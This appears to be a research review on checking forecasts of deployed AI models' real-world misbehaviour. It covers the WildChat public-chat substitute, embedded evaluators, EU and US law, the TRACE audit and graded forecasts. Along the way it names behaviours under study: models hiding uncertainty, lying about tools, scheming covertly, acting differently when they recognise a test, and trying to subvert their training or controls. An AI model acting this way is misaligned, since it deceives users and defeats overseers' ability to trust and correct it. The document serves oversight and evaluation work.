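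Developers can use harder tests and expert judges to track how much of the gap between scores and real effects comes from the model. The part that comes from people can change without a new model, for example if a social network starts placing persuasive chatbots in people's feeds or a criminal group learns to combine tools it already has. A forecast of real effects should therefore state its assumptions about access, attention and defence, so that the developer knows which changes would make the forecast out of date.

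## What can outside evaluators and regulators check?

Outsiders can't check a published forecast unless they can see what happened after release. Williams and colleagues could check OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 because the company holds users' conversations, the model's raw chains of thought and the rates observed after release. Outsiders usually see only summary figures. When the researchers miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates, nobody outside OpenAI had the records to catch the mistake.

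Developers can't simply publish users' conversations, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Outsiders therefore need either a substitute for those conversations or some access inside the company.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, had the newer model write a new final response, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

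The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a WildChat forecast is 20 cases per 100,000, an error of that size would put the real rate at about 8 or 49. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in 63.9 percent of comparisons. That is clearly better than guessing, but it still means picking the wrong model more than a third of the time.

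*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare, but not to warn that a rate will double. WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at close to the real rate, even though its old conversations came from models that didn't have this fault.

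Outsiders also lack the raw chains of thought that OpenAI's grader reads. Without them, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in Williams and colleagues' data, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model hides its doubts from the user. This larger increase makes sense because the evidence of doubt may appear only in the reasoning.

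WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. In six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for much of this, since the average error for misaligned behaviour overall was only 3.6-fold. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where few conversations involve long tasks, so the study doesn't show how badly WildChat would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

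Nobody has published a check against real use for other developers' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave safely. But Petri's scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults such as made-up facts, and if so, the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

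The judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias. To measure WildChat's errors for its own models, OpenAI needed the private data that WildChat is meant to replace. An outsider testing another company's model has to assume that WildChat's errors for that model are similar to those OpenAI measured.

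### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators with access inside a company could check that assumption. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for such access, arguing that tests of the final model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

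Confidentiality can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

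OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI for attempts by models to subvert their own training or the controls on them.

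Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many records of past training and evaluation runs. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

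The OpenAI agreements are narrower than METR's arrangement with Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise.

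These arrangements differ in how far they would let an evaluator compare a forecast with what happened:

- **Transluce** can judge whether OpenAI's tests are well designed and whether the graders make mistakes. Its published terms don't mention users' conversations or rates after release. It can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refuses.
- **Apollo** could compare what the tests bring out with what models do during internal use. This would be a real comparison with an outcome, but for employees' work rather than customers'.
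- **METR at Anthropic** is the best placed, if its access to internal tools includes monitoring records. When METR reviewed a risk report in 2025, the evidence Anthropic cited already included the observed behaviour of deployed models.

Neither Apollo nor Transluce lists scoring forecasts among its aims. Regular reviews would suit that work better than a single review before launch, because the outcomes of the last forecast would be known by the next review. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically instead of at each release. Several developers gave METR access to their strongest internal models, including raw chains of thought.

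### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring evidence that test results transfer. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to evaluations with external validity (results that hold outside the test) and to monitoring their models after release.

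As part of this monitoring, they give independent evaluators free access to the released model and, where available, its chains of thought. An evaluator could then run a test like the WildChat one and also grade the reasoning, but wouldn't have users' conversations to compare the results with.

| Condition | Closest commitment in the EU code | What a regulator would need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
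| Same-response | External validity | Responses to the same tasks in test-like and realistic settings |
| Overlap | External validity | The mix of requests in real use |
| Same-measurement | Internal validity, meaning that flaws in the test don't distort the result | The same grader's results before and after release |
| Fresh-test | Internal validity | Records of training and of how the developer chose the model |
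| No-reaction | Monitoring after release | How the mix of requests changed after launch |
| Independent-cases | Internal validity | Results for each prompt, not only totals |

The code doesn't require developers to forecast how often a particular misbehaviour will occur and then publish the rate they observe. But developers send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, so it is better placed than the public to ask for the forecast and the observed rate.

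California and New York require less evidence about the tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

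Neither state sets a standard for any of the six conditions. Incident reports can prove that a serious failure is possible in real use, even if the developer had ruled it out. They can't establish how often such failures happen, because they don't include the number of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

The EU AI Act has more detailed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. According to Mukundan and colleagues, these rules cover developers' assumptions about what their data measure. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST discusses external validity and recommends documenting assumptions, but it's voluntary. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to go further and prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim they rely on. It would state the evidence for the claim, its limits, and what happens if the evidence fails, such as withdrawing the claim or reconsidering decisions based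 on it.

### Auditing the claim instead of the score

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), a similar procedure for AI safety tests. The audit builds on their Evaluation Differential, the gap in a model's behaviour between test-like and realistic contexts. It produces a claim that the evidence can support, rather than a new score.

1. The auditor quotes the developer's claim and specifies the behaviour, the grader, the model version and the setting it applies to.
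2. The auditor builds test-like and realistic versions of the same tasks, then asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. If nobody can build a credible realistic version, the effect of the test setting remains undetermined.
3. The auditor gathers any evidence that the model recognises the test and lists the cues that might give it away.
4. The auditor runs the model on both versions and measures the gap, then removes the suspected cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
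5. The auditor publishes the original claim next to the narrower one that survives, with the reason for the change.

Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the procedure to OpenAI and Apollo's work on training models not to scheme. The evidence supports only the claim that covert actions became less common in the reported tests. OpenAI would need realistic tests before claiming the same reduction after release.

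An outsider can do most of this through a model's ordinary paid interface, which is TRACE's main practical advantage. Evidence from the model's internal activity helps but isn't essential. WildChat could supply some of the realistic contexts for a chat model, but evaluators have no comparable public collection for agents.

So far, Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE only to incidents that developers had already described publicly, and they didn't measure the gap in any of them. Running each task in several contexts is expensive, so they expect most audits to cover only a sample. TRACE mainly addresses the same-response and same-measurement conditions, and it can't show how customers will change their requests after a launch.

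The choice of realistic contexts matters most. If the developer alone defines them, it can choose ones in which the model does well, and the claim it already planned to make will pass the audit. Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors, or institutions that use the model, to help define the contexts and be able to challenge them. They also warn that developers could reword claims until they pass, so the report has to show how much each claim changed.

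### Publishing forecasts and grading them

A regulator could also judge developers by how well they predict their models' behaviour. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a developer first submits its test results. The regulator then writes new tests, describes them to the developer without letting it run them, and asks whether the model will succeed at each one. If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might require more testing, stricter monitoring or a delay.

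This approach doesn't require private conversations, so a regulator could start without solving the privacy problem. But regulators would be grading predictions about other tests, not about real use. A developer might accurately predict the results of a new set of chemistry questions and still be wrong about what customers will ask. It is also unclear whether skill at predicting ordinary failures carries over to rare and dangerous ones, which regulators may have no safe way to stage. Chan also accepts that running more tests might be a better use of the effort.

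Williams and colleagues suggest that developers put their forecasts in system cards and later report how accurate the forecasts were. This would test the prediction that matters for a release. It would also make it easier to judge the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want published, because a badly wrong forecast is a reason to check whether one of those assumptions is false.

An evaluator could check such a forecast without reading users' conversations. Before release, the evaluator would store the forecast, the grader's instructions and the rule for choosing conversations. After release, the developer would run the stored grader on its own records and return only the counts. The evaluator would still need some way to confirm that the developer had used the right conversations, and staff inside the company could help with that. The developer would also have to pay to grade many conversations,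 because at a rate of 5 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 would contain only about ten cases.

The scoring rule affects what developers will forecast. Because underestimating a danger can do more harm than overestimating it, a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Suppose a developer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per 100,000. If the penalty per case is three times as large for forecasts below the true rate as for those above it, the developer will do best on average by forecasting 40 rather than its middle estimate of 30, and readers would then see a cautious number presented as a best guess.

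Chan suggests also grading the developer's reasoning and penalising developers that repeatedly overestimate. A regulator could also score forecasts with a rule that rewards honest estimates, such as the likelihood score in the GPT-5.4 study, and set a cautious limit for release. Developers would then be tempted to forecast low to pass, so the score after release would have to have consequences for their next model. For instance, the regulator could require wider safety margins from a developer whose last forecasts were too low.
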